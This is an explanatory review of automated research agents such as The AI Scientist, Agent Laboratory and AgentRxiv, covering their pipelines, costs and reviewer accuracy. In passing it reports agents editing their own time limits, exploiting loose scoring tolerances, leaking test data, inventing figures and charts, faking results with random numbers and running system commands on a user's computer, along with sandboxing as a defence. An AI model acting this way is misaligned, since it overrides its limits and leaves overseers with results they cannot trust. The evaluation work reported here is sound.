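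EurekAgent, a system from June 2026, beat the previous best AI result on this problem by the same amount. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's packing with a result that had the same tolerance, so the comparison was fair, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that the new packing is better. The system also set records on two other problems. One is to split a range of whole numbers into two sets of equal size so that no difference between their members occurs too often. The other is to find how low the peak can be when a function is combined with a mirrored, shifted copy of itself.

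| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Best AI result before EurekAgent | EurekAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 2.635986 | 2.635999 |
| Two sets of numbers (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | 0.380870 |
| Function and its copy (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.502863 | 1.502861 |

Xin and colleagues argue that as general-purpose coding agents improve, developers should spend less effort prescribing each research step and more designing the environment agents work in. Their system, EurekAgent, runs Claude Code with GLM-5.1, an open model. One agent prepares the software, another proposes several ideas, and up to three agents develop them in parallel, in repeated rounds. The agents choose their own research methods.

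The system mostly restricts what the agents can access. The scorer and any test data sit outside their workspace, so agents can submit a solution and receive a score but can't read or change the scoring code. The system records official scores itself and blocks attempts to edit them. Agents can study work from previous rounds but not each other's work in the current one, which keeps them from all copying the same idea too early. The system also limits time and spending, saves every version of the code, and lets a person watch or redirect the agents.

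EurekAgent also wrote a program for one graphics-processor task that ran about 4% faster than the best human entry. It won medals in six of seven selected MLE-bench competitions, one more than the best earlier systems. The circle-packing run cost less than $11. However, the experiments did not test the same agents without the restrictions, so they don't show how much the environment contributed. Hiding the scorer also prevents only some kinds of exploitation, since an agent that can't see the code can still raise its reported score by exploiting a loose tolerance.

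Other safeguards address faults in the score. AlphaEvolve's rounding step removed the need for a numerical tolerance when scoring matrix multiplication algorithms. Google tested the scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured its effect in real data centres. When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a low-level program for running language models, the scorer compared the new code's output with the original's on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

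### Proof checkers as scorers

A program search has much less to exploit in a proof checker such as Lean, which checks every step rather than accepting approximate answers or testing a sample of cases. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify the result.

In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score partial progress. A proof checker rejects a proof with one bad step, just as it rejects a useless one. But it also reports where the proof fails, and an author can divide a theorem into smaller statements and prove them one at a time. Stronger models can use this feedback to write very long proofs. Even if nobody reads the proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches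 the intended theorem.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within days, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

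## The AI Scientist: the first pipeline from idea to paper (2024)

Program search and proof checking both start from a problem that a person has stated. In August 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia released The AI Scientist, which proposes its own questions within a field that a person chooses. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first system to automate the whole research process. They applied it to machine learning, where experiments need only a computer.

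### Choosing an idea

A person has to give The AI Scientist a template, a short working program that trains a small model. The template comes with a script for drawing charts, an empty paper in a conference's format and one or two example ideas. The template fixes the data and the kind of model, and the system looks for something to change.

One template is for diffusion models, the kind of program behind many image generators. A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise added to real examples. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The template uses points on a flat surface instead of images. The points form a circle, a line, a pair of crescent moons or a dinosaur, and the model learns to generate new points in the same shape.

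The AI Scientist builds an archive of ideas by prompting a language model for one idea at a time. Each prompt includes the template's code and the earlier ideas. The model writes a title and an experimental plan, scores the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and can revise it over three rounds. Lu and colleagues designed the archive to hold review scores from finished papers, so later ideas could build on earlier results. In practice they generated all the ideas first, which let them run the experiments in parallel, and they saw no drop in the average review score.

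The AI Scientist, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its base model, came up with the idea for a paper called "DualScale Diffusion" in the sixth round of one diffusion run. A diffusion model may get the outline of the dinosaur right but blur the details, or the reverse. The plan was to split the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail, and have it learn how much weight to give each branch at every step. Claude rated the idea 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty.

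Next, the system checks the literature. The model queries Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, and receives the abstracts of the top ten results. It can search up to ten times before it decides whether the idea is novel, and the system drops the idea if it is not. DualScale passed this check. Lu and colleagues, some of whom have published on diffusion models, also believed that few people had studied the idea.

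The scores and the literature check are weak filters. Yamada and colleagues published a list of 50 ideas from another run, on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. The model gave most of these ideas the same interest score, 9. Idea 46 largely repeats idea 15, since both propose tracking how much information the network's layers carry about its inputs and outputs, yet the system labelled both novel. A search of published papers can't catch this kind of repetition, because the earlier idea exists only in the archive.

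### Running the experiments

The AI Scientist carries out its plan through Aider, an open-source coding assistant that uses a language model to edit files. The work goes in a fixed order:

1. Aider plans up to five experiments and edits the template's code for the first one.
2. The system runs the code for up to two hours. If the code crashes or runs out of time, Aider receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to four times.
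3. Aider writes the results in a journal, a text file of notes, and uses them to plan the next experiment.
4. After the last experiment, Aider edits the script that draws the charts and describes each chart in the notes.

In some runs, the system changed its own time limit instead of shortening the experiment. Lu and colleagues advise running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited storage and internet access.

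For DualScale, the new network predicts the noise as

w₁(t) × G(x, t) + w₂(t) × L(x, t)

where x is the position of a noisy point and t is the step. G and L are the predictions of the global and local branches, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the global branch predicts a sideways shift of 0.6, the local branch predicts 0.2, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the network's prediction is 0.5. The weights change with t, so the network can favour one branch early in the process and the other later. After poor early results, Aider redesigned the part of the network that sets them.

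The template measures success by an estimate of KL divergence, which is 0 when the generated points have the same distribution as the real ones and grows as the two distributions move apart. The estimate fell from 0.989 to 0.862 on the dinosaur dataset, a 12.8% improvement, but rose slightly on the moons dataset, from 0.090 to 0.093.

An error in the code makes the improvement hard to interpret. The local branch should have received an enlarged version of each point, with four numbers instead of two. The program calculated all four but passed on only the first two, so the branch in effect received the same point in different coordinates, and there was no obvious reason for it to specialise in detail. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network instead worked as a mixture of experts, a common design in which parts of a network learn to divide the work, but nobody has tested this. The local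 branch alone was also as large as the whole original network, so the extra size could explain some of the gain. A fair test would compare DualScale with an ordinary network of the same size. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system has difficulty running such comparisons within its limit on experiments.

### Writing the paper

Aider fills in the empty paper one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion. It works from the journal and the descriptions of the charts, because this version of the system can't view images. Its instructions are to use only real results. It then searches Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds to write the related work section and add missing citations. Most of the reading therefore happens too late to influence the experiments. Finally, Aider cuts repetition, and the system turns the text into a PDF, taking up to five rounds to correct formatting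 errors.

The DualScale paper was 11 pages long. Lu and colleagues checked its main table against the experiment logs, and every number matched. The text was less reliable. It described a worse result on the moons dataset as a "3.3% improvement". The system had no way of knowing which graphics processor had been used, but the paper named one, incorrectly. It also called one version of the method "Run 2", a label from the logs, and cited only nine sources.

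The system's automated reviewer, also a language model, gave the paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection. Its review listed the simple data, the large amount of computation required and the lack of a theoretical explanation as weaknesses. The review also included a request for more detail on how the enlarged points affected the local branch, but did not identify the error. Lu and colleagues compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works.

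### Three research areas and the cost of a paper

Lu and colleagues tested the system on diffusion, grokking and language modelling, with four base models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the best papers. The table gives its results, with the scores that the automated reviewer gave in 2024 and those that Yamada and colleagues published in 2026:

| Research area | Ideas | Labelled novel | Finished papers | Mean score, 2024 | Mean score, 2026 | Highest score, 2024 | Highest score, 2026 |
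|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 51 | 49 | 38 | 3.82 | 2.97 | 6 | 4 |
| Language modelling | 52 | 50 | 20 | 4.05 | 2.89 | 5 | 3 |
| Grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 3.44 | 3.40 | 5 | 5 |

The system finished papers on 83 of the 154 ideas. The top score for diffusion papers was 6, about the average for accepted papers at NeurIPS. This supported the 2024 claim that the system could produce papers above the acceptance threshold of a leading conference. The 2026 figures seem to come from the same runs, since the numbers of ideas and the costs match and the numbers of papers nearly match. The 2026 scores are lower, probably because the researchers had replaced the reviewer's base model by then. No paper scored above 5 with the new reviewer, so the claim depended on which model reviewed the papers.

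The language-modelling template was hard to improve because researchers had already optimised the task heavily. Some of the system's ideas scored impressively by leaking later text to the model meant to predict it. Results on grokking were more useful. One paper found that two standard ways of setting a network's starting values led to much earlier grokking than the usual defaults. Lu and colleagues thought this worth studying further. Another paper included an invented chart. Yamada and colleagues report that a human team later published a journal article on an idea very similar to one of the system's, and carried it out better.

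Lu and colleagues put the cost at less than $15 a paper. Each run with Sonnet 3.5 cost about $250 in model fees, or $7 to $13 per finished paper. GPT-4o cost $19 to $23 per paper because it often failed to write valid formatting code and so finished fewer papers. These figures exclude the time people spent writing templates and the cost of computing, which took about 12 hours per run on a machine with eight H100 processors. The experiments were deliberately small, and a study that needed large models would cost far more.

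### The Automated Reviewer

The 2024 reviewer used GPT-4o and cost 25 to 50 cents a review. The current version, called the Automated Reviewer, uses OpenAI's o4-mini. The model reads the text of a paper and writes five separate reviews from the same prompt, following NeurIPS guidelines. Each review lists strengths and weaknesses, gives scores and recommends acceptance or rejection. The model then acts as an area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and combines the five into a meta-review with a final decision.

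Yamada and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, which publishes its decisions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected. It scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, but its underlying model, o4-mini, might have seen those decisions in training. It scored 66% on papers from 2025, which postdate the model's training data.

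The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. One committee accepted 206 of the papers, and the other accepted 99 of those (48%). The first committee rejected 558, and the other also rejected 462 of those (83%). The two rates average about 65%, which Yamada and colleagues give as 66%.

| | Accepted papers it also accepts | Rejected papers it accepts | Balanced accuracy |
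|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |

The overall figures are equal, but the errors are opposite. The human committee turned down about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer let through about half of those that ICLR had rejected. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether an accepted paper is good. If p is the share of papers that deserve acceptance, a the share of those that a reviewer accepts, and b the share of the others that it accepts, then the share of its acceptances that are correct is

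p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose 1,000 papers are submitted and 320 deserve acceptance, matching ICLR's 32% acceptance rate in 2025. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 266 of the deserving papers and 354 of the others, so 43% of its acceptances would be correct. A human committee would accept about 154 of the deserving papers and 116 of the others, so 57% of its acceptances would be correct.

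If only 50 of the 1,000 papers deserved acceptance, which may be more realistic for a system that produces papers cheaply, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 of them along with 494 others. Only 8% of the papers it accepted would deserve it, compared with 5% of all the papers. Of the papers a human committee accepted, 13% would deserve it.

These calculations assume the conference's decision was correct, and the comparison with people is inexact because the human figure comes from a different set of papers. Yamada and colleagues had few alternatives, because no other major machine-learning conference releases all its decisions and no other modern experiment measures human consistency in this way. The test may also have been slightly too easy, because the accepted ICLR papers were final versions, which authors could revise after review, while the rejected ones were the original submissions.

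Much of the leniency may come from the prompt. In a smaller test with single reviews, Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject a paper when unsure. It then accepted 18% of the papers that had actually been rejected, down from 45%, and still accepted 59% of those that had been accepted. If 32% of papers deserved acceptance, about 61% of the model's decisions to accept would be correct. They kept the original prompt because balanced accuracy barely changed, but the stricter prompt looks better for picking out good papers.

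The reviewer reads only the manuscript, so no prompt would let it find an error that appears only in the code. Yamada and colleagues found that papers by The AI Scientist scored higher when it used newer base models. The trend is clear, but for the same reason, some of it could come from better writing rather than better experiments.

### An outside test

Most early enthusiasts had not tried the system themselves. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system with GPT-4o as the base model. A third-year undergraduate set it up. They chose the topic of reducing the energy use of recommender systems, programs that predict what a person will like. Their template trained a simple recommender on a standard set of film ratings. They supplied two example ideas, and The AI Scientist added ten.

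The system labelled all 12 ideas novel, although several were well known, including micro-batching, which means training on a few examples at a time. Another was e-fold cross-validation, an example Beel and colleagues had supplied themselves. Semantic Scholar already listed papers on it under that exact name. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keyword matching.

Five of the 12 experiments never ran because Aider could not fix the coding errors. In the other seven, Aider's first edit made the program only 8% longer on average, and later edits added much less.

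The e-fold experiment ran but tested almost nothing. In k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k parts and trains the model k times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. The e-fold method saves energy by choosing a smaller number of parts, e, that still gives a reliable result. The AI Scientist planned to compare values of e from 2 to 5, but its code used 2 every time and never ran k-fold for comparison. The results still made e-fold look better than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues consider impossible because e-fold can save energy but can't improve on k-fold's estimates.

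The seven experiments that ran produced seven manuscripts. Four had faults such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here", and four contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper cited five sources, and only five of the 34 citations in total were to work from 2020 or later. One manuscript described its method as energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use rose.

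The built-in reviewer rejected all seven, but missed the most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. The reviewer in the 2026 test was lenient instead, and the base model is a likely reason for the difference. Lu and colleagues had found that GPT-4o rejected 67% to 76% of accepted papers when it made the decision itself. They brought this below 40% by ignoring its decisions and accepting any paper that it scored at least 6.

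The seven manuscripts cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each. After installing the software, people spent about 25 hours on the project, including 15 writing the template, or about three and a half hours per manuscript. Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a paper of similar quality. They compare the output to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline, but call the achievement remarkable. The system produced complete papers that a reviewer or instructor might take for human work if they only skimmed them. Beel and colleagues expect later systems to overcome most of the faults.

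Beel and colleagues judged the system more harshly than its creators did, partly because the two groups looked at different papers. Lu and colleagues based their verdict on one selected paper by Sonnet 3.5, while Beel and colleagues examined everything that GPT-4o produced. Their test covered only one template and one dataset. A poor set-up probably doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-4o finished papers on seven of 12 ideas (58%) in this test, compared with 45 of 154 (29%) in the creators' own runs.

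### What the later version fixed

The AI Scientist-v2, the 2025 version whose papers went to peer review, addressed several of these faults. It writes its own starting code, so nobody has to prepare a template, and it can load public datasets. It searches the literature while it develops ideas, and uses tree search for its experiments instead of following one plan. It can also repeat an experiment with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance. A model that can read images checks the charts.

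In 2026, Yamada and colleagues reported that other faults remained: similar ideas across runs, incorrect code, unfair comparisons and invented citations. They repeated the 2024 advice not to take the papers' scientific content at face value, and to treat the papers as hints of ideas that researchers could follow up.

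## Agent Laboratory: research on an idea supplied by a person (2025)

The AI Scientist often repeated its own earlier ideas or proposed ones that other researchers had already published. Agent Laboratory, which researchers at the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University released in January 2025, leaves the idea to a person. The user enters a research question, and the system reviews the literature, runs experiments and returns a report and the code. Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) justify this choice with evidence that language models' ideas can seem novel but tend to be weak on feasibility and practical detail. They intend the report as a starting point, so that the user can scale up the experiment and write the real paper.

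### Phases and roles

Each agent is a language model with a job title and its own prompt. The PhD agent's prompt, for example, describes it as a computer science PhD student at a top university.

| Phase | Step | Agents | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Literature review | PhD student | Summaries of five relevant papers |
| Experimentation | Planning | PhD student, postdoc | A plan naming the models, data and steps |
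| Experimentation | Data preparation | PhD student, two engineers | Code that loads the data |
| Experimentation | Running experiments | Engineer, using mle-solver | Experiment code and results |
| Experimentation | Interpretation | PhD student, postdoc | An agreed reading of the results |
| Report writing | Writing | PhD student, professor, using paper-solver | A report |
| Report writing | Refinement | PhD student, three reviewers | A decision to finish or go back |

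For the literature review, the PhD agent searches arXiv, an online archive of research papers. It can request the abstracts of the top 20 results, read a full paper or add a paper to its collection. The agents then discuss the plan in writing, with instructions to aim for a very simple experiment. When they interpret the results, they are prompted to provide accurate numbers but also "an exciting interpretation that could make a compelling paper", which may encourage them to overstate what they found.

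The system has two modes. In autonomous mode, each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. In co-pilot mode, the system stops after every step, and a person either approves the work or sends it back to be redone, with notes such as a request to include a missing paper.

### The mle-solver loop

The mle-solver module writes and runs the experiment code. It starts by having the model write a complete program from the plan, then repeats six steps:

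1. Choose. It picks one of its best programs so far at random. In the standard settings, it stores two.
2. Change. The model either edits a range of lines or replaces the whole program.
3. Run. If the new program crashes, the model receives the code and the error message and tries to repair it, up to three times. If the repairs fail, mle-solver moves on to a different change.
4. Score. The model, now prompted as a professor, reads the plan, the code and the printed output. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the program followed the plan and produced the proper output.
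5. Reflect. The model writes notes on how to fix the error or raise the score, for use in later attempts.
6. Keep. The module tries several changes in each round, and the best one replaces the weakest stored program if it scores higher.

One question Schmidgall and colleagues used was whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. Suppose the plan is to test a model on 500 questions, with the options in their original order and then shuffled. One stored program tests only the original order and scores 0.6. The other tests both orders, but on just 100 questions, and scores 0.8. The module picks the first program and makes two attempts to improve it. One adds the shuffled options, crashes, and scores 0.7 after a repair. The other is a new program that tests both orders on all 500 questions and scores 0.9. This new program replaces the one that scored 0.6, and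 the next round starts from either the 0.8 or the 0.9 program.

AIDE ranks its programs by measured accuracy, but a question about word order has no such number to maximise, because finding no effect would be as good an answer as finding a large one. The module therefore relies on a model's judgment, which could favour a program whose output only looks right. The search is also short, as the standard settings allow three rounds and ten minutes per experiment.

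### The paper-solver loop

The paper-solver module first creates an empty paper with eight sections, from abstract to discussion. The model fills in one section at a time and can search arXiv for papers to cite. It then edits the text a few lines at a time, and the module accepts an edit only if the file still compiles into a readable document. An adapted version of The AI Scientist's automated reviewer scores each new draft, and the module keeps the highest-scoring one. The reviewer again has no access to the code or the experiment's output.

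After the last edit, three reviewer agents assess the paper, and the PhD agent decides whether to finish or return to an earlier step, such as planning.

### Human and automated scores

To compare base models, Schmidgall and colleagues had the system write 15 papers in autonomous mode, with GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview each answering the same five questions. Ten PhD students volunteered to rate three papers each, or two ratings per paper. They also scored the papers as NeurIPS reviewers would, and the researchers compared those scores with the automated reviewer's.

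| Base model | Experiments (out of 5) | Writing (out of 5) | Usefulness (out of 5) | Overall, people (out of 10) | Overall, automated (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| o1-mini | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| o1-preview | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

The differences between models' scores are weak evidence of which is better. On experiments, o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 0.6 points, but most of that comes from a single question about how noise affects image-recognition models. Without that question, the lead is about 0.1. The usefulness ratings are high partly because the students were told to judge whether the report gave them something to build on, and not to compare it with human work.

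The gap between people and the automated reviewer is much larger. People gave the papers an average score of 3.8, and the automated reviewer gave them 6.1. Accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 averaged 5.85, so the automated scores put the papers slightly above a typical accepted paper and the human scores put them far below it. Subtracting a fixed amount from the automated scores would not correct them, because the automated reviewer ranked GPT-4o first and people ranked it last.

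The students read only the reports, so their lower scores did not come from inspecting the code. The widest gap was on clarity, which anyone can judge from the text. The automated reviewer gave 3.6 out of 4, and people gave 2.4. One likely cause is that paper-solver had already selected the versions that this kind of reviewer scored highest, which could inflate the automated scores. Earlier tests of the reviewer also used papers written by people, and its accuracy on those may not carry over to papers written by a model. The students knew that an AI tool had written the reports, which may have made them harsher, but that harshness would have to account for a gap of more than two points on a ten-point scale.

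An automated score is therefore poor evidence that a generated paper would pass peer review, especially if the system used the same automated reviewer to improve the paper. Automated scores may also rank systems incorrectly. Schmidgall and colleagues found their own system's reports less satisfying than The AI Scientist's, with poorer figures, although the automated reviewer gave their system's reports higher scores.

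### Working with a person

In the test of co-pilot mode, each participant produced one paper on a topic of their own and one on a question from the earlier list, mostly with o1-mini. The average scores are multiples of 0.25, which suggests that only about four people took part.

Outside reviewers gave these papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the autonomous ones. The gains were largest in technical quality and soundness. Scores for significance and contribution barely changed, so guidance seems to have improved the execution of the studies more than what they added to the field. With so few papers, the overall gain could be due to chance. The preprint stated that human feedback "significantly improves" quality, but the version Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2025 leaves out "significantly".

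The participants rated the experiments in their own papers 2.38 out of 5, while the students had given o1-mini's autonomous papers 3.2. According to Schmidgall and colleagues, the participants had difficulty getting the agents to carry out exactly what they had in mind, so they may have been disappointed by reports that other readers would find acceptable. They still rated the system 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness to their research and 4 for ease of use.

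### Cost, reliability and Kaggle medals

A paper cost $2.33 and took 19 minutes with GPT-4o, $7.51 and an hour with o1-mini, and $13.10 and 103 minutes with o1-preview. Schmidgall and colleagues report an 84% saving over The AI Scientist, which cost about $15 per paper, but that figure is for GPT-4o, whose papers people scored lowest. With o1-preview the saving is about 13%. Writing the report accounted for 74% of GPT-4o's cost and running the experiments for 8%. The experiments were small enough to run from a laptop.

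Schmidgall and colleagues report success rates of 93% to 96% for the entire workflow, averaged over its seven steps. The literature review succeeded 60% of the time with GPT-4o, 70% with o1-mini and 80% with o1-preview. Since the later steps depend on the literature review, a GPT-4o run would complete the workflow without a failure only about 60% of the time.

The researchers also tested mle-solver separately on ten of the easier competitions in MLE-bench. It won four medals, compared with two for AIDE, two for a general-purpose agent called OpenHands and none for the agent from MLAgentBench. It beat the median human entrant in six competitions, and AIDE did so in five. Here the researchers replaced the model's opinion with measured accuracy on 20% of the training data, so the medals are evidence that the search works with a reliable score but don't show how well it works in Agent Laboratory's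 normal use. mle-solver also received tips drawn from Kaggle notebooks, which the standard benchmark does not supply.

### Where runs went wrong

Most of the failures that Schmidgall and colleagues list are basic. During the literature review, models often requested abstracts repeatedly until they ran out of steps, and long papers could exceed the amount of text a model can read. Before the researchers set a limit, paper-solver sometimes needed up to 100 searches to find any paper. Some experiments gave 0% accuracy for every method, and mle-solver ran out of rounds before correcting them. It also often wrote a command that shut down the whole program, and sometimes ran system commands on the user's computer. The system commands did no harm, but the researchers recommend safeguards.

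The system's structure also limited every report to the same sections and at most two figures, and it prevented the agents from managing a project with many interdependent files.

Some reports, especially those by GPT-4o, described things that had not happened. One report on noisy images included a paragraph about tuning the number of "reasoning steps" to the complexity of the query, which had nothing to do with the experiment. Schmidgall and colleagues call such fabrications uncommon, but they were a bigger problem in the next project.

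### AgentRxiv: laboratories that read each other's reports

Each run of Agent Laboratory started afresh, without building on earlier results as scientists do. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) connected several copies of the system, called laboratories, through a shared server. Each laboratory uploads its finished reports, and the others can find them immediately by searching for text with a similar meaning. Before planning an experiment, a laboratory reads five reports from the server and five papers from arXiv.

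This time the researchers supplied a goal instead of an idea. The agents, running on o3-mini, had to find prompting methods that would raise the accuracy of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

| Set-up | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with a plain prompt | 70.2% |
| One laboratory without access to earlier reports | 73.4% to 73.8% |
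| One laboratory with access, 40 papers | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories sharing reports, 120 papers | 79.8% |

Access to earlier reports made a clear difference. Three more runs with one laboratory averaged 77.4%, so the 78.2% was not a fluke. Picking the best of many attempts can't easily explain the gap either, because the laboratory without access also reported its best result and stopped improving after about ten papers. Sharing between laboratories added less. Three laboratories solved only eight more problems out of 500 than one did, and cost $280 instead of $92. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, compared with 23 for one laboratory. If that means seven papers each, the total was about the same, so sharing produced the result sooner without reducing the amount of work.

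It is harder to tell whether the laboratories were accumulating knowledge or tuning their prompts to one benchmark. The researchers identified each new best method by its score on the same 500 problems, with no separate set for the final test. The reports also told later agents which methods had scored well, so the server passed on information about the test along with the ideas. (Outside researchers later found that a selection step in Agent Laboratory itself could see test results.)

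The winning method also uses more computation than the plain prompt. It prompts GPT-4o mini for two answers, one with little randomness and one with more, and measures how similar they are. If they are similar enough, it uses the answer with the higher stated confidence. Otherwise it prompts the model a third time to reconcile them. Some of the gain may come from prompting the model two or three times. A comparison with a majority vote over three ordinary answers would show how much. Schmidgall and Moor found that their better methods were mostly variations on existing ones, though they think this one may be new.

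Results on other benchmarks are the best evidence that the agents found something general. With the method unchanged, GPT-4o mini rose from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions and from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of reasoning, but only from 36.4% to 38.9% on GPQA Diamond. Tuning to particular mathematics problems would not produce gains in medicine. Across five models, however, the average gain on MATH-500, the benchmark where the agents had developed the method, was only one percentage point, and GPQA scores fell slightly. The MATH-500 average includes GPT-4o mini, so the other four models probably gained even less.

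So the laboratories built on earlier work, but mainly by refining prompts for one fairly weak model. Testing on new mathematics problems would show how much of the improvement was specific to the original 500. Schmidgall and Moor acknowledge that raising a benchmark score is only part of scientific discovery.

A shared server can also spread errors. When code crashed, the repair step sometimes deleted the central part of the method or wrote a program that printed realistic results based on random numbers. Other reports contained invented figures after the experiment failed. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that paper-solver contributed by favouring papers with higher reported results. They checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy, but a laboratory could read a new report as soon as another uploaded it, so a false result could have influenced later work before anyone noticed.

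### Between predefined tasks and open discovery

With Agent Laboratory, a person chooses the question, as in a predefined task, but the system chooses the data, the method and the measure of success. Someone then has to read and judge the report, as in open discovery. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the system as a co-pilot that complements human ideas, in contrast to The AI Scientist.

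AgentRxiv let the agents come up with their own ideas but restricted them to a benchmark and score that people had set, which made the work similar to program search. This made progress easy to measure, whereas the ratings of Agent Laboratory's ordinary reports depended on whether a student or a language model judged them.

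## AI-written papers at peer review (2025 to 2026)

Students gave Agent Laboratory's reports far lower scores than an automated reviewer did, but the students knew that an AI tool had written the reports. Peer review offered a fairer test, because reviewers could read AI-written papers among ordinary submissions without knowing which ones AI had written. In 2025 three companies, Sakana AI, Autoscience and Intology, each announced that their systems' papers had passed peer review.

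### A pipeline that writes its own starting code

The AI Scientist-v2 no longer needs a template. A person provides a broad topic, and the system writes a proposal resembling a paper's abstract. It then writes its own code and improves that code with a tree search adapted from AIDE.

Each node in the tree is one attempt at an experiment. A language model writes a plan and a program, which the system runs for up to an hour. The system then draws charts of the results and passes them to a model that can read images. If the program crashes, or a chart has a fault such as a missing legend, the system labels the node "buggy". It works on several nodes at once, repairing some buggy ones and improving some that work. *The AI Scientist-v2* divides the search into four stages:

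1. First working version. This stage ends when a simple version of the experiment runs.
2. Tuning. The system adjusts settings such as the length of training until the results are stable and the program has run on at least two datasets.
3. Main experiments. The system carries out its research plan until the computing budget runs out. If experiments finish much faster than expected, it suggests more complex ones.
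4. Ablations. These also continue until the budget runs out.

At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage starts from there. The system also repeats the chosen experiment with different random seeds.

Like Agent Laboratory, the system ranks its attempts using a model's evaluation, which here covers the measurements, how training progressed and the charts. A poor choice at the end of one stage affects every later stage.

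Yamada and colleagues published the tree from a study of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue instead of the feature that matters. If most of the 3s in a set of handwritten digits are red, for example, a network may learn to call any red digit a 3 and then fail on a green 3. The system proposed to discourage this by slowing learning in some of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It first built a set of digits with misleading colours. In other nodes, it balanced the combinations of colour and digit, because some groups could otherwise be empty, and tuned how strongly to slow the weights. It also fixed a crash and added two collections of photographs, one of celebrities' faces and one of birds against land or water, where a network may learn to recognise the background. The ablations varied the strength of the penalty, how it adapted during training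 and the length of a warm-up period.

Yamada and colleagues tested whether more searching leads to better papers by running the system with four limits on the number of nodes, from roughly 5 to 30, and scoring the papers with their Automated Reviewer. The average score rose with the number of nodes but stayed between about 3.2 and 4 out of 10, where 4 is a borderline rejection. Because the reviewer's only input is the finished paper, some of the increase could come from extra datasets and ablations that make a paper look more thorough.

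### The ICLR workshop experiment

To test its AI-written papers with human reviewers, the team submitted them to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on the limitations of deep learning, including negative results. ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Reviewers knew some submissions were AI-written but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-written. The team agreed in advance to withdraw its papers whatever the outcome, because researchers had not settled whether AI-written work should appear alongside other papers.

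The system wrote every word of the three papers it submitted, but people selected the ideas, experiments and drafts. They picked the ideas that best fitted the workshop and seemed feasible. They then discarded experiments whose code failed or did not test the hypothesis, and drafts with faults such as broken citations or repeated charts. For one paper, on detecting crop pests, they also chose the dataset and changed the prompt to encourage practical topics.

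The numbers of candidates in the table come from the supplement to the paper by Yamada and colleagues, and the reviewers' scores come from Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* (2025). The first two papers came from the same pool of 25 ideas.

| Subject of the paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Drafts | Reviewers' scores (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling new combinations | 25 | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 |
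| Label noise | 25 | 6 | 7 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 |

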